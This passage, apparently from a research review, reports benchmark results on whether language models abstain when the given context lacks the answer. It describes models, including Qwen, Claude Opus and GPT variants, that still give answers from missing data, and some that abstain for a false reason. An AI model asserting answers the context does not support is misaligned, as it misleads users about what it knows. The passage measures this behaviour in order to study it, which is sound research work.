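Models identified missing information, the flaw closest to a near-miss, more easily than the other five kinds. This may be partly because they used "missing information" as a default, since it made up a quarter of all their predictions on single passages. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its abstention score by less than one point.

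*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets, many of which contain questions that are themselves unanswerable, such as those with false premises or unknown answers, so its average is of little use for judging how models handle near-miss contexts. Its most relevant result is that extra training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24 percent on average. The newer open models in PFaithBench mostly fit this pattern. Qwen3.6 27B answered in 56.6 percent of the insufficient contexts with reasoning on and 27.9 percent with it off. In Qwen3.5 9B, however, reasoning cut this error from 32.1 to 17.3 percent.

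Tests of more capable models increasingly use agentic tasks. On *AgentAbstain*'s adjusted measure, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained in 77.6 percent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.7 percent and GPT-5.4 in 64.0 percent. Those tasks require deciding whether to act, which involves more than judging a passage. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) is closer to reading comprehension. It gives models a search tool and multi-step questions that become unanswerable partway through, and it separates abstentions that identify the broken step from those that are vague or blame a valid step. That distinction would also help with near-misses, since a model that abstains on the Harlow passage, saying it "doesn't mention the bridge", has made the right choice for a false reason.

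*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives the most direct result for a recent leading model. It withdrew the data needed to answer questions in 18 scientific tasks. When it added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", Claude Opus 5.5 chose it in 59 percent of runs on the withdrawn data and never on the original data. Without the data, the model still gave the answer in the key 37 percent of the time, down from 85 percent when the option was absent. Opus 5.5 clearly responded to the missing data without becoming reluctant in general, but it failed to abstain in about two out of five runs where the data were missing. The rate could be quite different for ordinary questions, because the test covered only 18 tasks and gave the model an explicit option to abstain.

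Developers' own tests may cover easier cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing context, either an absent attachment or an unfilled placeholder. These contexts are empty, like the placeholders that Qiu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen recognized perfectly. The same model recognized almost none of the near-misses.
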